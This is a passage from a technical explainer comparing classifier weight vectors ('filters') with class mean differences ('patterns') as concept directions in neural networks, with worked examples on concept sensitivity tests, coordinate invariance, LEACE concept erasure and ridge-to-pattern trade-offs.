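With the first weight set to 1, the best second weight k is again the negative of the covariance divided by the second neuron's variance, or −0.5/0.6 = −0.83. The filter (1, −0.83) therefore points 40 degrees below the signal. The distractor doesn't change the class means, which are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference is still (1, 0).

Tilting the filter reduces the noise variance from 0.60 to 0.18 and raises the AUC from 0.82 to 0.95.

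The filter tilts down if the distractor rises to the right, and up if it falls. In an earlier version of Pahde and colleagues' article, the main text defines the distractor as (sin τ, −cos τ), which falls to the right at 45 degrees, but the covariance matrix in the appendix is for (sin τ, cos τ), which rises. With the minus sign, the covariance is −0.5, k is +0.83, and the filter tilts 40 degrees up instead of down.

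The size of the tilt depends on the distractor's angle:

| Angle of the distractor to the signal | Best weights, with the first set to 1 | Angle of the filter to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 15° | (1, −1.50) | 56° |
| 45° | (1, −0.83) | 40° |
| 75° | (1, −0.24) | 14° |
| 90° | (1, 0) | 0° |

At 0 degrees, the filter can't cancel the distractor without also cancelling the signal. At 90 degrees, the distractor doesn't affect the neuron that contains the signal. The tilt is largest for distractors that lie close to the signal without coinciding with it. The class mean difference is (1, 0) in every row.

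These are the weights of linear discriminant analysis, but Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression also favors weights whose scores vary less. If two weight vectors give the same average scores, the one with less variance has the higher expected likelihood, because the likelihood falls faster when noise pushes an example the wrong way than it rises when noise pushes it the right way. For support vector machines, their proof covers only the version that requires perfect separation.

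The mean difference equals (1, 0) only on average. With 30 examples of each kind, the second entry is typically off by 0.2, which turns the vector by about 11 degrees. With 3,000 examples of each kind, the error shrinks to about 1 degree. The filter's 40-degree error would remain with any amount of data.

### Stretching a neuron

Pahde and colleagues' other toy experiment changes a neuron's scale. Multiplying all of one neuron's activations by γ also multiplies both of its class means, and therefore its entry in the pattern, by γ. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the neuron's optimal weight is instead divided by γ, because this keeps the product of weight and activation the same and so preserves the classifier's predictions and likelihood.

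In the toy experiment there is no rotated distractor, and γ is 1,000 for the neuron that contains the signal. Suppose logistic regression found the weights (5, 0.05) before the stretch, with the small second weight due to chance. This vector is less than 1 degree from the signal. After the stretch, the weights are (0.005, 0.05), which is 84 degrees from the signal. The stretch makes the pattern a thousand times longer but doesn't change its direction. Normalising the features first would avoid the problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people who train CAVs commonly skip this step.

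They call the pattern "invariant under feature scaling" in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix shows that the pattern scales along with the features. Its direction stays the same in the experiment only because the signal lies entirely in the neuron they scale. If the signal were (1, 1) and γ were 10, the pattern would become (10, 1), and its angle from the first neuron's axis would fall from 45 degrees to 6. The pattern would still be correct, because the concept would now change the first neuron ten times as much as the second. A filter of (1, 1) would become (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees away from the new pattern.

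### The same network in other coordinates

Scaling matters because the scale of a neuron is partly arbitrary. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large, but the network gives the same output for every input. A measure of how much the network relies on a concept shouldn't depend on which of these two versions training produced.

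Pahde and colleagues consider only one stretched neuron at a time, but the reasoning extends to any linear change of coordinates that can be undone. Such a change replaces each activation **a** with M**a**, where M is an invertible matrix, and puts M⁻¹ in front of the upper part of the network so that all outputs stay the same. The three vectors then change as follows:

- The pattern **p** becomes M**p**, because M multiplies both class means.
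- The gradient **g** becomes M⁻ᵀ**g** (the transposed inverse of M times **g**), because a step in the new coordinates equals M⁻¹ times that step in the old ones.
- The filter **w** of an unpenalised classifier becomes M⁻ᵀ**w**, because these weights give every example the same score as before.

With the pattern as the concept vector, M and its inverse cancel in the concept sensitivity:

(M⁻ᵀ**g**) · (M**p**) = **g** · **p**

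With the filter, they don't:

(M⁻ᵀ**g**) · (M⁻ᵀ**w**) = **g** · (MᵀM)⁻¹**w**

This equals **g** · **w** for every gradient and filter only if M is a rotation or a reflection.

A gradient is measured in output per unit of activation, and a pattern in activation per unit of concept. Activation cancels in their product, which leaves output per unit of concept. A filter is measured in concept per unit of activation, so its product with the gradient has squared activation in the denominator and depends on the scale of the neurons.

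Rescaling a neuron can even change the sign of the filter's sensitivity. In the leaning clouds of the first section, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −0.8). If the gradient is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 with the pattern and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 with the filter. Making the second neuron's activations ten times as large, without changing the network's outputs, changes the gradient to (1, 0.2) and the filter to (1, −0.08). The sensitivity is still 1 with the pattern, but it is now 0.98 with the filter. A TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so with the filter this example would be counted differently even though the network's outputs are the same.

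Researchers usually rescale concept vectors to length one, which makes the size of the pattern's sensitivity depend on the coordinates. But rescaling multiplies every input's sensitivity by the same positive number, so the signs and the TCAV score stay the same.

The argument also holds for larger steps. RCAV, the test in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, moves the activation along the concept vector and records how the probability of a class changes. A step equal to the full mean difference gives the same output in any coordinates, but a step along the filter does not. RCAV originally used the filter. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the pattern instead, following a suggestion by Pahde and colleagues.

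The filter and pattern coincide when M is chosen to whiten the noise, which means giving it equal variance in every direction and no correlations. A sensitivity test with the filter in these coordinates gives the same sign as a test with the pattern in the original ones. The angle between a network's filter and pattern therefore depends on the coordinates. In the leaning clouds, it is 39 degrees at first and 5 degrees after the second neuron is stretched tenfold.

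None of this proves that the mean difference contains only the concept, because the difference between any two activations changes with the coordinates in the same way as the pattern. For example, if the striped photographs are also darker on average, the mean difference includes darkness in every coordinate system.

### Settings and cost

The pattern has no settings to tune, while most filters have at least a penalty strength. For ridge regression with a squared penalty of strength λ, the weights are

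**w** = (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹ Cov[**a**, t]

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and I is the identity matrix. If λ is zero, this is the ordinary filter. If λ is very large, it outweighs Σₓ and the weights point along Cov[**a**, t], which is the pattern. In the example with the rotated distractor, the filter is 40 degrees from the signal at λ = 0, 23 degrees at λ = 0.6 and 3 degrees at λ = 10. Someone who picks the penalty for the best accuracy therefore also picks a point between filter and pattern, usually without intending to.

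The direction of a classifier's weights can depend as much on the random sample as on the settings. In Pahde and colleagues' toy experiments with overlapping clouds of points, the direction of a support vector machine's weights changed from one random seed to the next, while the pattern stayed close to the signal.

Computing the pattern takes two class averages, which can be updated as each activation arrives. A filter also depends on how the neurons vary together, and the covariance matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than neurons, as is often the case for concept vectors, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and a penalty or similar restriction is needed to determine a unique filter. The pattern comes from a regression, so it can also be restricted. For example, a researcher who expects the concept to involve few neurons can add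 a penalty that sets small entries to zero.

Pahde and colleagues report that patterns are also less affected than filters by small concept sets and labelling errors. For random labelling errors, this is because the errors shorten the difference between the class means without changing its direction. If one in ten examples in each set belongs in the other, each class mean moves a tenth of the way towards the other, so the difference becomes 20 percent shorter.

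## The case for the weight vector: detection and separation from co-occurring concepts

Pahde and colleagues concede that filters may be a better choice than patterns for detecting whether a concept is present in an input. A detector has to classify each new activation correctly, so it needs to cancel the distractors that hide the concept. Filters may also be useful as directions. If two concepts tend to appear together, the class mean difference for one contains part of the other, but a filter can sometimes separate them.

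### The best possible detector

Suppose the activations with and without the concept have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, as in the leaning clouds. Everything an activation **a** reveals about the label is in the ratio of its probability density with the concept to its density without it. The logarithm of each density contains the term −½**a**ᵀΣ⁻¹**a**. This term is the same for both classes, so it cancels when we take the difference of the logarithms, which leaves

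log ratio = (**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹**a** + constant

This is the LDA score apart from the constant, so even a large neural network given the same activation could not separate the two classes better.

In the example with correlated noise, the filter (1, 2) puts the class means 4.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.0 for the pattern. If both classes are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between the means, the filter misclassifies about 1 percent of examples and the pattern about 7 percent.

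Real concept sets often violate the assumption of equal covariance. Photographs of stripes, for instance, are probably more alike than random photographs. The quadratic terms then don't cancel completely, and the best detector is no longer linear. A fitted classifier may still beat the mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression uses all the training activations rather than just the two class means, which can help if the means alone don't separate the classes well.

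### Reading a state or locating a function

Haufe and colleagues regard locating a brain function and reading a brain state as equally important goals that need different methods. A filter can mislead a surgeon who has to locate a function, but the designer of a brain-computer interface has to read a state and would be wrong to rely on the pattern. In Blankertz and colleagues' simulation, for example, the pattern is zero at the electrode that picks up only the distracting rhythm. An interface that used the pattern as its weights would ignore this electrode and have an error rate of at least 37 percent instead of 16 percent.

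Concept bottleneck models resemble the interface because their final classifier receives only the concept scores. Pahde and colleagues argue that this classifier can work even if the concept vectors point in the wrong direction, but that it depends on how well each vector separates its concept.

The heartbeat example supports this. The filter's score is s, while the pattern's score is s + d. A final classifier that receives only s + d can't recover s, because the pattern has a zero entry for the channel that records the heartbeat. With several concepts, the final classifier could subtract the heartbeat if another score contained it, but nothing guarantees that one will. Pahde and colleagues tested only sensitivity tests and model correction, so the advantage for bottleneck models is supported by this argument and not by their experiments.

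### When the noise changes

A filter is the best detector only for noise like that in its training data. In the leaning clouds, the weights (1, −0.8) work because the two neurons tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8 in new photographs, the same weights add up the noise instead of cancelling it, and the AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The pattern's AUC stays at 0.92 because the pattern ignores the second neuron. The filter is the better detector when the correlation is above 0.4.

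In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in the activations of LLaMA-2 language models. They used the mean difference to classify new kinds of statements. For statements from the same distribution as the training data, they multiplied it by the inverse covariance matrix, which turns it into the LDA filter. So although they prefer the mean difference as the concept's direction, they use a filter for detection when they expect the noise to stay the same.

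The filter can also remain the better detector when the data changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic regression with the mean difference on three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses each vector both to detect a behaviour and to steer the model's output by adding the vector to the activations. Its conclusions rest mainly on examples unlike the training data. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detection and the mean difference was better at steering. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, the mean difference was better at detection and logistic regression was better at steering. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal partly to the data.

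### What the mean difference picks up

Beards and neckties often appear together in photographs of celebrities. Suppose that each appears in half of the photographs and that the correlation between them is 0.6. Then 80 percent of the people with beards wear a necktie, compared with 20 percent of the others. If a beard adds (1, 0) to the activation and a necktie adds (0, 1), the class mean difference for beards is

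(1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.2) × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6)

This is 31 degrees from the direction of beards, and more photographs would not reduce the angle. The same calculation gives a mean difference of (0.6, 1) for neckties. The cosine similarity between the two mean differences is 0.88, although the directions of the two concepts are perpendicular.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overlap in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. The pattern-CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", which often occur together, pointed in very similar directions. When they added the necktie vector to the internal code of an image generator, the people in the resulting pictures gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties.

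A filter can do better here. Suppose each neuron also has independent noise with variance v. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

Σₓ = [0.25 + v, 0.15; 0.15, 0.25 + v]

because a label that is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25, and two such labels with a correlation of 0.6 have a covariance of 0.15. The covariance of the activations with the beard label is (0.25, 0.15). Multiplying this by the inverse of Σₓ gives weights in the ratio

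(0.04 + 0.25v) : 0.15v

| Noise variance v | Filter, with the first weight set to 1 | Angle of the filter to beards | Angle of the mean difference to beards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.52) | 27° | 31° |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.23) | 13° | 31° |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.04) | 2° | 31° |

With little noise, the first neuron is almost enough to tell whether there is a beard, and the necktie adds almost nothing. With more noise, a necktie becomes useful evidence of a beard, so the second neuron gets a substantial weight. The filter therefore separates the two concepts only as far as doing so improves its predictions.

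### Directions that are not perpendicular

So far, the two concepts have had perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that a necktie adds (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees from the direction of beards. As the noise vanishes, the filter for beards must stop responding to neckties, so its weights become (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) and 37 degrees from the direction of beards.

The same condition appears in Haufe and colleagues' proof as WᵀA = I, where the columns of W are the filters and those of A are the patterns. The product of each filter with its own pattern is 1, and its product with every other pattern is 0. This condition doesn't depend on the correlation between the concepts. In the noiseless case, the filter is 37 degrees away from the concept's pattern even if beards and neckties are independent, whereas the mean difference would then match the pattern's direction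 exactly.

With a correlation of 0.6, the better choice depends on the angle between the two directions:

| Angle between the concept directions | Error of the noiseless filter | Error of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0° | 31° |
| 75° | 15° | 27° |
| 60° | 30° | 22° |
| 45° | 45° | 17° |

The two errors are equal when the angle is about 66 degrees. At smaller angles, the filter is further from the concept than the mean difference it was supposed to improve on.

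Marks and Tegmark argue against logistic regression with a case in which the concept is truth and a second, independent feature has a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. They add that such overlap may be typical of deep networks if the superposition hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features can't all have perpendicular directions.

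Neither kind of vector reliably separates correlated sources, but Haufe and colleagues still think it matters that only filters also give weight to unrelated channels. In the earlier example with perpendicular directions, if only the first neuron is noisy and a third neuron records nothing but that noise, the pattern for beards is (1, 0.6, 0) and the filter is (1, 0, −1). The pattern includes the necktie neuron, whose activity depends statistically on beards. The filter leaves out that neuron but gives a large weight to the third, which has nothing to do with beards or neckties.

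The pattern's entry for the necktie neuron may be acceptable on a map of everything that varies with a brain process. But to test whether a network uses the concept of a beard, rather than beards and whatever accompanies them, a researcher needs a vector that excludes neckties.

### Keeping companions out of the mean difference

Two brain processes may be correlated because of the brain itself or because of the stimuli the experimenter chose, and Haufe and colleagues say that data analysis can't distinguish these cases. Researchers who compute concept vectors choose their own examples, so they can often remove a correlation before computing the vector.

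When the concept is an artifact, it often co-occurs mainly with the class that the network is supposed to recognise. If timestamps appear mostly on pictures of melanomas, the mean difference between pictures with and without timestamps also contains features of melanomas. Delzer and Bender therefore advise drawing the examples with and without the artifact from a single class. Otherwise, they warn, the pattern follows a "superposition of confounding and causal concepts". They give the same advice for filters, so they don't rely on a classifier alone to separate the artifact from the class. In the beard example, using only people with neckties gives a mean difference of exactly (1, 0).

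Computing a concept vector from examples of a single class removes only the other features that are constant within that class. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 percent of the CelebA photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others. They also added a white box to 50 percent of the photographs with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without. Restricting the examples to blond people would remove hair colour from the timestamp vector, but 0.4 times the direction of the box would remain.

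They trained a network to recognise blond hair on these photographs, and it came to rely on the timestamp. When they projected out the mean difference for timestamps, accuracy improved slightly on test photographs that all had timestamps, but dropped sharply on photographs without them. They then adjusted the vectors for all 42 concepts together, with a penalty on the cosine similarity between them. Projecting out the new timestamp vector gave good accuracy on both test sets. They compared the new vector only with mean differences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filter would have worked as well.

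The penalty makes the vectors perpendicular whether or not the network's concept directions are. If neckties add (0.6, 0.8), making the two vectors perpendicular must turn at least one of them away from its concept. Erogullari and colleagues monitored the AUC to guard against this, and it fell sharply when the penalty was very strong. But a vector can have a high AUC and still point in the wrong direction, as in the example of the leaning clouds.

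Paired examples are a more thorough remedy. If each example with the concept has a counterpart that differs only in the concept, everything the two share cancels when we subtract their activations. The mean difference is the average of these differences, so it contains no co-occurring concepts. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs by inserting artifacts into images. Bajwa and Poesio used pairs of prompts that describe the model as either honest or deceptive, followed by the same unfinished statement of fact, and computed the vector from the activations on that statement.

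Pairs are harder to construct for some concepts. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the two replies in a pair answer the same user, but every sycophantic reply is false and every candid one is true. Subtracting one from the other can't separate sycophancy from falsehood, and neither can a classifier trained on the same labels. In 29 percent of the candid examples, the user is right and the reply agrees. These examples reduce the correlation between sycophancy and agreement, but agreement still contributes 0.71 times its direction to the mean difference.

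Marks and Tegmark reduced the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability by combining datasets in which the correlation has opposite signs. In their statements about which country a city is in, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. When they insert "not", the correlation becomes −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to the right country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. When both kinds of statement are combined, the contributions of probability to the mean difference largely cancel.

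If the companion has labels, a researcher can leave the examples as they are and regress the activations on both labels at once:

**a** ≈ **p**₁t₁ + **p**₂t₂ + **b**

Here t₁ and t₂ are the labels for beards and neckties, and **p**₁ and **p**₂ are their patterns. This is Haufe and colleagues' regression for several factors, with known labels in place of the extracted factors. For two balanced labels with correlation r, it amounts to correcting one mean difference by the other. With **d**₁ and **d**₂ for the mean differences,

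**p**₁ = (**d**₁ − r**d**₂)/(1 − r²)

In the example with perpendicular directions, this is

[(1, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0.6, 1)]/0.64 = (1, 0)

If neckties instead add (0.6, 0.8), the mean differences are (1.36, 0.48) for beards and (1.2, 0.8) for neckties, and the formula again gives (1, 0). Joint regression therefore recovers the beard direction even where the filter fails, as long as the effects of the two concepts are additive.

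Joint regression makes the estimate less stable. With the same noise and number of examples, the sampling variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two concepts. That factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 at 0.95. At a correlation of 1, as between sycophancy and falsehood in Bajwa and Poesio's data, the formula divides by zero. Joint regression also requires a label for every co-occurring concept, so it can't remove one that nobody has thought of. A filter for beards needs no necktie labels, and it still removes most of the necktie signal if the noise is low and the two directions are close to perpendicular.

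## The case for using the two vectors as a pair

A filter reads a concept from an activation, and a pattern describes how the concept changes the activation. Some researchers therefore keep both vectors for each concept and choose between them based on the task.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe the two vectors as linear predictions in opposite directions, much as Pahde and colleagues do. The pattern predicts the activation from the concept, and the filter predicts the concept from the activation. Fel and colleagues chose the pattern for training networks not to rely on certain concepts. If a concept moves the activation along the pattern, a linear output ignores the concept only when its weights are perpendicular to the pattern. An output whose weights are perpendicular to the filter can still depend on the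 concept. In Haufe and colleagues' example with correlated noise, the filter is (1, 2) and the pattern is (3, 0). An output with weights (2, −1) is perpendicular to the filter, but it still changes by 6 when the class changes.

Once we know the covariance matrix Σₓ of the activations, we can compute the direction of either vector from the other, because the pattern points along Σₓ**w** and the filter along Σₓ⁻¹**p**. Keeping the pattern is useful because the covariance can change. Haufe and colleagues suggest computing a new filter from an old pattern when the noise changes but the signal doesn't. In the leaning clouds, the filter's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.80 when the correlation of the noise switched from 0.8 to −0.8. The old pattern (1, 0) and the new covariance give the filter (1, 0.8), which brings the AUC back to 0.99. This takes no new labels, since the covariance depends only on the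 activations.

Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a few of a large set of directions, already contain such pairs. For each feature, the encoder multiplies the activation by one vector to compute how strongly the feature is present. The decoder then scales another vector by that strength and adds it to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder's vector for detecting a concept and the decoder's for specifying it. They cite evidence that the two vectors differ in practice, with the encoder's tilting away from features that often occur with its own.

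Some questions need both vectors at once. How much a concept contributed to one prediction depends on how much of the concept the activation contains and on how much the output rises per unit of concept:

contribution = (**w** · (**a** − **a**₀)) × (**g** · **p**)

Here **g** is the gradient, **a**₀ is a reference activation, and **w** and **p** are scaled so that **w** · **p** = 1. Suppose an activation in the leaning clouds differs from the reference by (3, 1) and the gradient is (1, 2). Applying the filter (1, −0.8) to this difference gives 2.2 units of the concept, and the sensitivity along the pattern (1, 0) is 1, so the contribution is 2.2. Measuring the concept with the pattern would give 3, which includes noise that the two neurons share. Measuring sensitivity with the filter would again give the wrong sign. Neither factor in the formula depends on the scale of the neurons.

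Doumanoglou and colleagues use such products to draw heat maps showing how much each concept in each part of an image contributed to a class.

### Learning pairs without labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues call the pattern the encoding direction and the filter the decoding direction. They learn hundreds of these pairs at once from images without concept labels. A convolutional layer has one activation vector for each patch of the image. The method sorts the patches into concepts, and the researchers then name the concepts by comparing them with an annotated set of images.

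Each filter has a threshold that determines whether a patch belongs to its concept. The training loss favours filters that together assign each patch to few concepts, with clear decisions and wide margins. It penalises filters that accept almost no patches or too many.

The pattern is the covariance of the activations with the filter's output, as in Haufe and colleagues' formula, but Doumanoglou and colleagues compute it only over the patches that the filter accepts. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the two concepts are negatively correlated over all patches, and a car pattern computed over all of them would include the tree direction with a minus sign. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume that among the car patches alone, the strength of the car signal is independent of the other concepts.

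Another loss pushes each filter towards a right angle with the patterns of all the other concepts, so that its output doesn't change when those concepts do. A further loss shifts an image's activations to a point where no filter indicates whether its concept is present or absent, and favours directions for which the network's class prediction at that point is as uncertain as possible. This should steer the search towards concepts that the network uses.

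Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial eight-dimensional activations containing three concepts and two distractors, whose directions were random and generally not perpendicular. The filters found every patch of each concept, and the patterns matched the true directions. On signals between 0 and 5, the filters' outputs had a typical error of 0.06. Without the loss for right angles, the filters still classified the patches perfectly, but the error rose to 0.31 and the patterns were less accurate. A filter can thus detect a concept perfectly and still measure its signal too poorly to give the right pattern. The artificial data followed the additive model that the method assumes, so good results were easier to get than in a real network.

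For real networks, where nobody knows the true directions, they devised a different test. They took images that contain a concept, changed the pixels step by step to raise the filter's output, and fitted a line to the path of the activations. If the filter measures the signal that the pattern describes, the activations should move along the pattern. In the image classifiers ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90 percent of the patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this line. Random directions in layers of this size would almost never come close to 0.7, but that similarity allows an angle of 46 degrees. The share was about the same without the loss for right angles, so the test may be too coarse to detect the kind of error seen in the artificial data.

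The concepts were also easier to recognise than those from two standard methods for splitting activations into directions. With 448 directions in ResNet18, the filters' average precision (the share of accepted patches that show the concept) was 0.82 or 0.83, depending on the version of the method. It was 0.67 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.25 for principal component analysis (PCA). But the network was less sensitive to the learned patterns (about 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the PCA directions (0.73). Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions combine several concepts and therefore affect many classes. If so, a large effect on the output is poor evidence that a direction represents a single concept.

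### Removing a concept with both vectors

Removing a concept takes one vector **g** to measure how much of it an activation contains and another vector **d** to subtract. If the activations have a mean of zero, the new activation is

**a**′ = **a** − (**g** · **a**)**d**

with **g** · **d** = 1. Its covariance with the label t is

Cov[**a**′, t] = Cov[**a**, t] − (**g** · Cov[**a**, t])**d**

Fel and colleagues point out that the remaining covariance can be zero only if **d** points along Cov[**a**, t], which is the pattern. Projecting out the filter uses the filter's direction for both **g** and **d**, so it leaves some covariance behind unless the filter and pattern point the same way. In the example with correlated noise, it changes the class mean difference from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.2). The original classifier can no longer detect the concept, but a new one with weights (2, −1) is wrong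 about 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the original before the projection.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repeatedly training a classifier on what remains of the activations and projecting out its weights. In the example, a second round would delete the one remaining dimension and with it everything else the activations contained. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) applied INLP to the language model BERT to erase each word's part of speech. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

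LEACE rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because replacing every example with its class mean can't raise a linear classifier's average loss when the loss is convex, as the usual ones are. If the means are equal, this replacement turns all examples into the same point, and the classifier can only make a constant guess. By the theorem, linear erasure requires removing the class mean difference, and subtracting along the pattern does this with any **g** for which **g** · **p** = 1.

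An orthogonal projection uses the pattern as **g**, so it also removes any distractor that happens to lie along the pattern. LEACE uses the filter:

**a**′ = **a** − (**w** · (**a** − **ā**))**p**

where **ā** is the mean activation and **w** · **p** = 1. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear map that erases the concept, with or without an added constant, changes the activations less in mean squared distance. They describe the calculation in three steps: whiten the activations, project orthogonally, and undo the whitening. The filter and pattern coincide in the whitened coordinates, so an orthogonal projection is the right choice there. LEACE is also optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, which means that rescaling the neurons doesn't change what it removes. Rescaling does change what an orthogonal projection removes.

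In the heartbeat example, the channels are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is the heartbeat. Projecting out the pattern sets the first channel to zero, which removes the heartbeat as well as the signal. LEACE computes the signal as x₁ − x₂ and subtracts only that from the first channel, so the heartbeat remains in both channels. Belrose and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which the mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

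For the example with correlated noise, the filter with the right length is (1/3, 2/3) and the pattern is (3, 0). The three ways of removing the class have these effects:

| Operation | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Class mean difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the filter | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | 0.53 | (2.4, −1.2) |
| Project out the pattern | (0, x₂) | 3.27 | (0, 0) |
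| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 2.67 | (0, 0) |

LEACE leaves −2x₂ in the first channel, which is the best linear prediction of that channel from the second and preserves 60% of its variance. If we knew the class of every new input, we could subtract the pattern according to the label and reduce the mean squared change to 2.25. We need the filter because the label is usually unknown and we have to estimate it from the activation.

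Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models, using either LEACE or SAL, an orthogonal projection that removes the same covariance with the labels. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL caused the larger increase in all seven models. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL damages other useful information, and that someone who used only SAL would overestimate how much the models depend on parts of speech. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the choice of **g** may not explain the whole gap.

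LEACE can make individual activations longer. In the example, it turns (0, 1) into (−2, 1), which is more than twice as long. An orthogonal projection never lengthens an activation measured from the mean. At certain layers of some language models, the activations grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by using a weighted average of LEACE and the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would increase the total variance. The average still erases the concept because both projections map the pattern to zero.

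Erasing a concept can also affect concepts correlated with it. Suppose beards and neckties have perpendicular directions and a correlation of 0.6, as in the previous section, and there is no noise. A necktie is then evidence of a beard, so erasing all linear information about beards has to change the necktie neuron too. LEACE uses (1, 0) as the filter for beards and subtracts along the class mean difference, (1, 0.6). This lowers the necktie neuron's activation by 0.3 for people with beards and raises it by 0.3 for everyone else. A sensitivity test for beards alone would need the direction (1, 0) instead, so the right pattern also depends on the task.

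If the network's own task depends on neckties, a different **g** can help. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. It also notes that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal, because the AUC depends on the order of the scores rather than their averages. This can happen when the two classes' scores are skewed differently.

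### Between filter and pattern

As the penalty in ridge regression grows, the weights turn from the filter towards the pattern. For the example with correlated noise, a penalty of strength λ gives weights proportional to

(0.15 + λ, 0.30)

| λ | Weights, with the first set to 1 | Angle to the pattern | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° | 2.3% |
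| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 15° | 5.4% |
| Limit for large λ | (1, 0) | 0° | 6.9% |

The error rates are for equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the class means. A vector from the middle of the table is a compromise between the filter and the pattern. At λ = 0.15, the vector makes more than twice as many errors as the filter and is still 45 degrees from the pattern. Keeping both vectors avoids this trade-off.

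Fel and colleagues describe the same range with continuum regression, a method they credit to Stone and Brooks. For a direction **v** of length one, let R² be the squared correlation between the score **v** · **a** and the label, and let V be the variance of the score. Continuum regression finds the direction that maximises

R² × V^γ

With γ = 0, only the correlation counts, and the result is the filter. With γ = 1, the result is the pattern, because R² × V is a quarter of the squared distance between the class means along **v**, and that distance is greatest along the class mean difference. In the example, the filter predicts the class better than the pattern (R² = 0.84 versus 0.69), but the activations vary much less along it (V = 0.53 versus 3.27).

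Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the ridge formula with

λ = γV/(1 − γ)

so both methods pass through the same directions between the filter and the pattern. The angle to the pattern falls quickly as γ rises, from 63 degrees at γ = 0 to 44 at γ = 0.1 and 5 at γ = 0.5. Ridge regression stops at the pattern, but continuum regression can go beyond it. As γ grows further, the direction turns towards the first principal component, along which the activations vary most regardless of the label. In the example, this lies 5 degrees from the pattern, on the side away from the filter. When Fel and colleagues used such directions to stop a network from relying on image backgrounds, a range of values around γ = 1 worked about equally well.

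A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, as in lasso regression, doesn't lead to the pattern. Suppose a concept raises one neuron by 1 and another by 0.5. A strong ridge penalty turns the weights towards (1, 0.5), but a strong lasso penalty keeps only the neuron with the larger covariance with the concept. The weights then point along (1, 0), which is 27 degrees from the pattern. This example supports Haufe and colleagues' warning that sparse filters, which have few nonzero weights, don't imply sparse patterns.

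Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings with 64 channels and compared logistic regression weights with the signal's true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty, although they had tuned both penalties on held-out data. When they converted the same three filters into patterns with the covariance formula, the correlations rose to at least 0.96.

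They still recommend penalising the filter when data is scarce, because a penalised filter may extract the signal more accurately, and the pattern's accuracy depends on that. But someone who expects the signal in only a few channels could penalise Σₓ**w**, the pattern that the weights imply, instead of **w** itself when fitting the classifier.

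## How far weights stray from the signal when the signal is known

Haufe and colleagues chose the noise in their two-channel example to produce a 63-degree angle between filter and signal. To measure how far weights stray in less hand-picked data, researchers need a signal they know or can check independently. Some have simulated whole recordings, and others have added artificial signals to real ones.

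### A simulation with 64 channels

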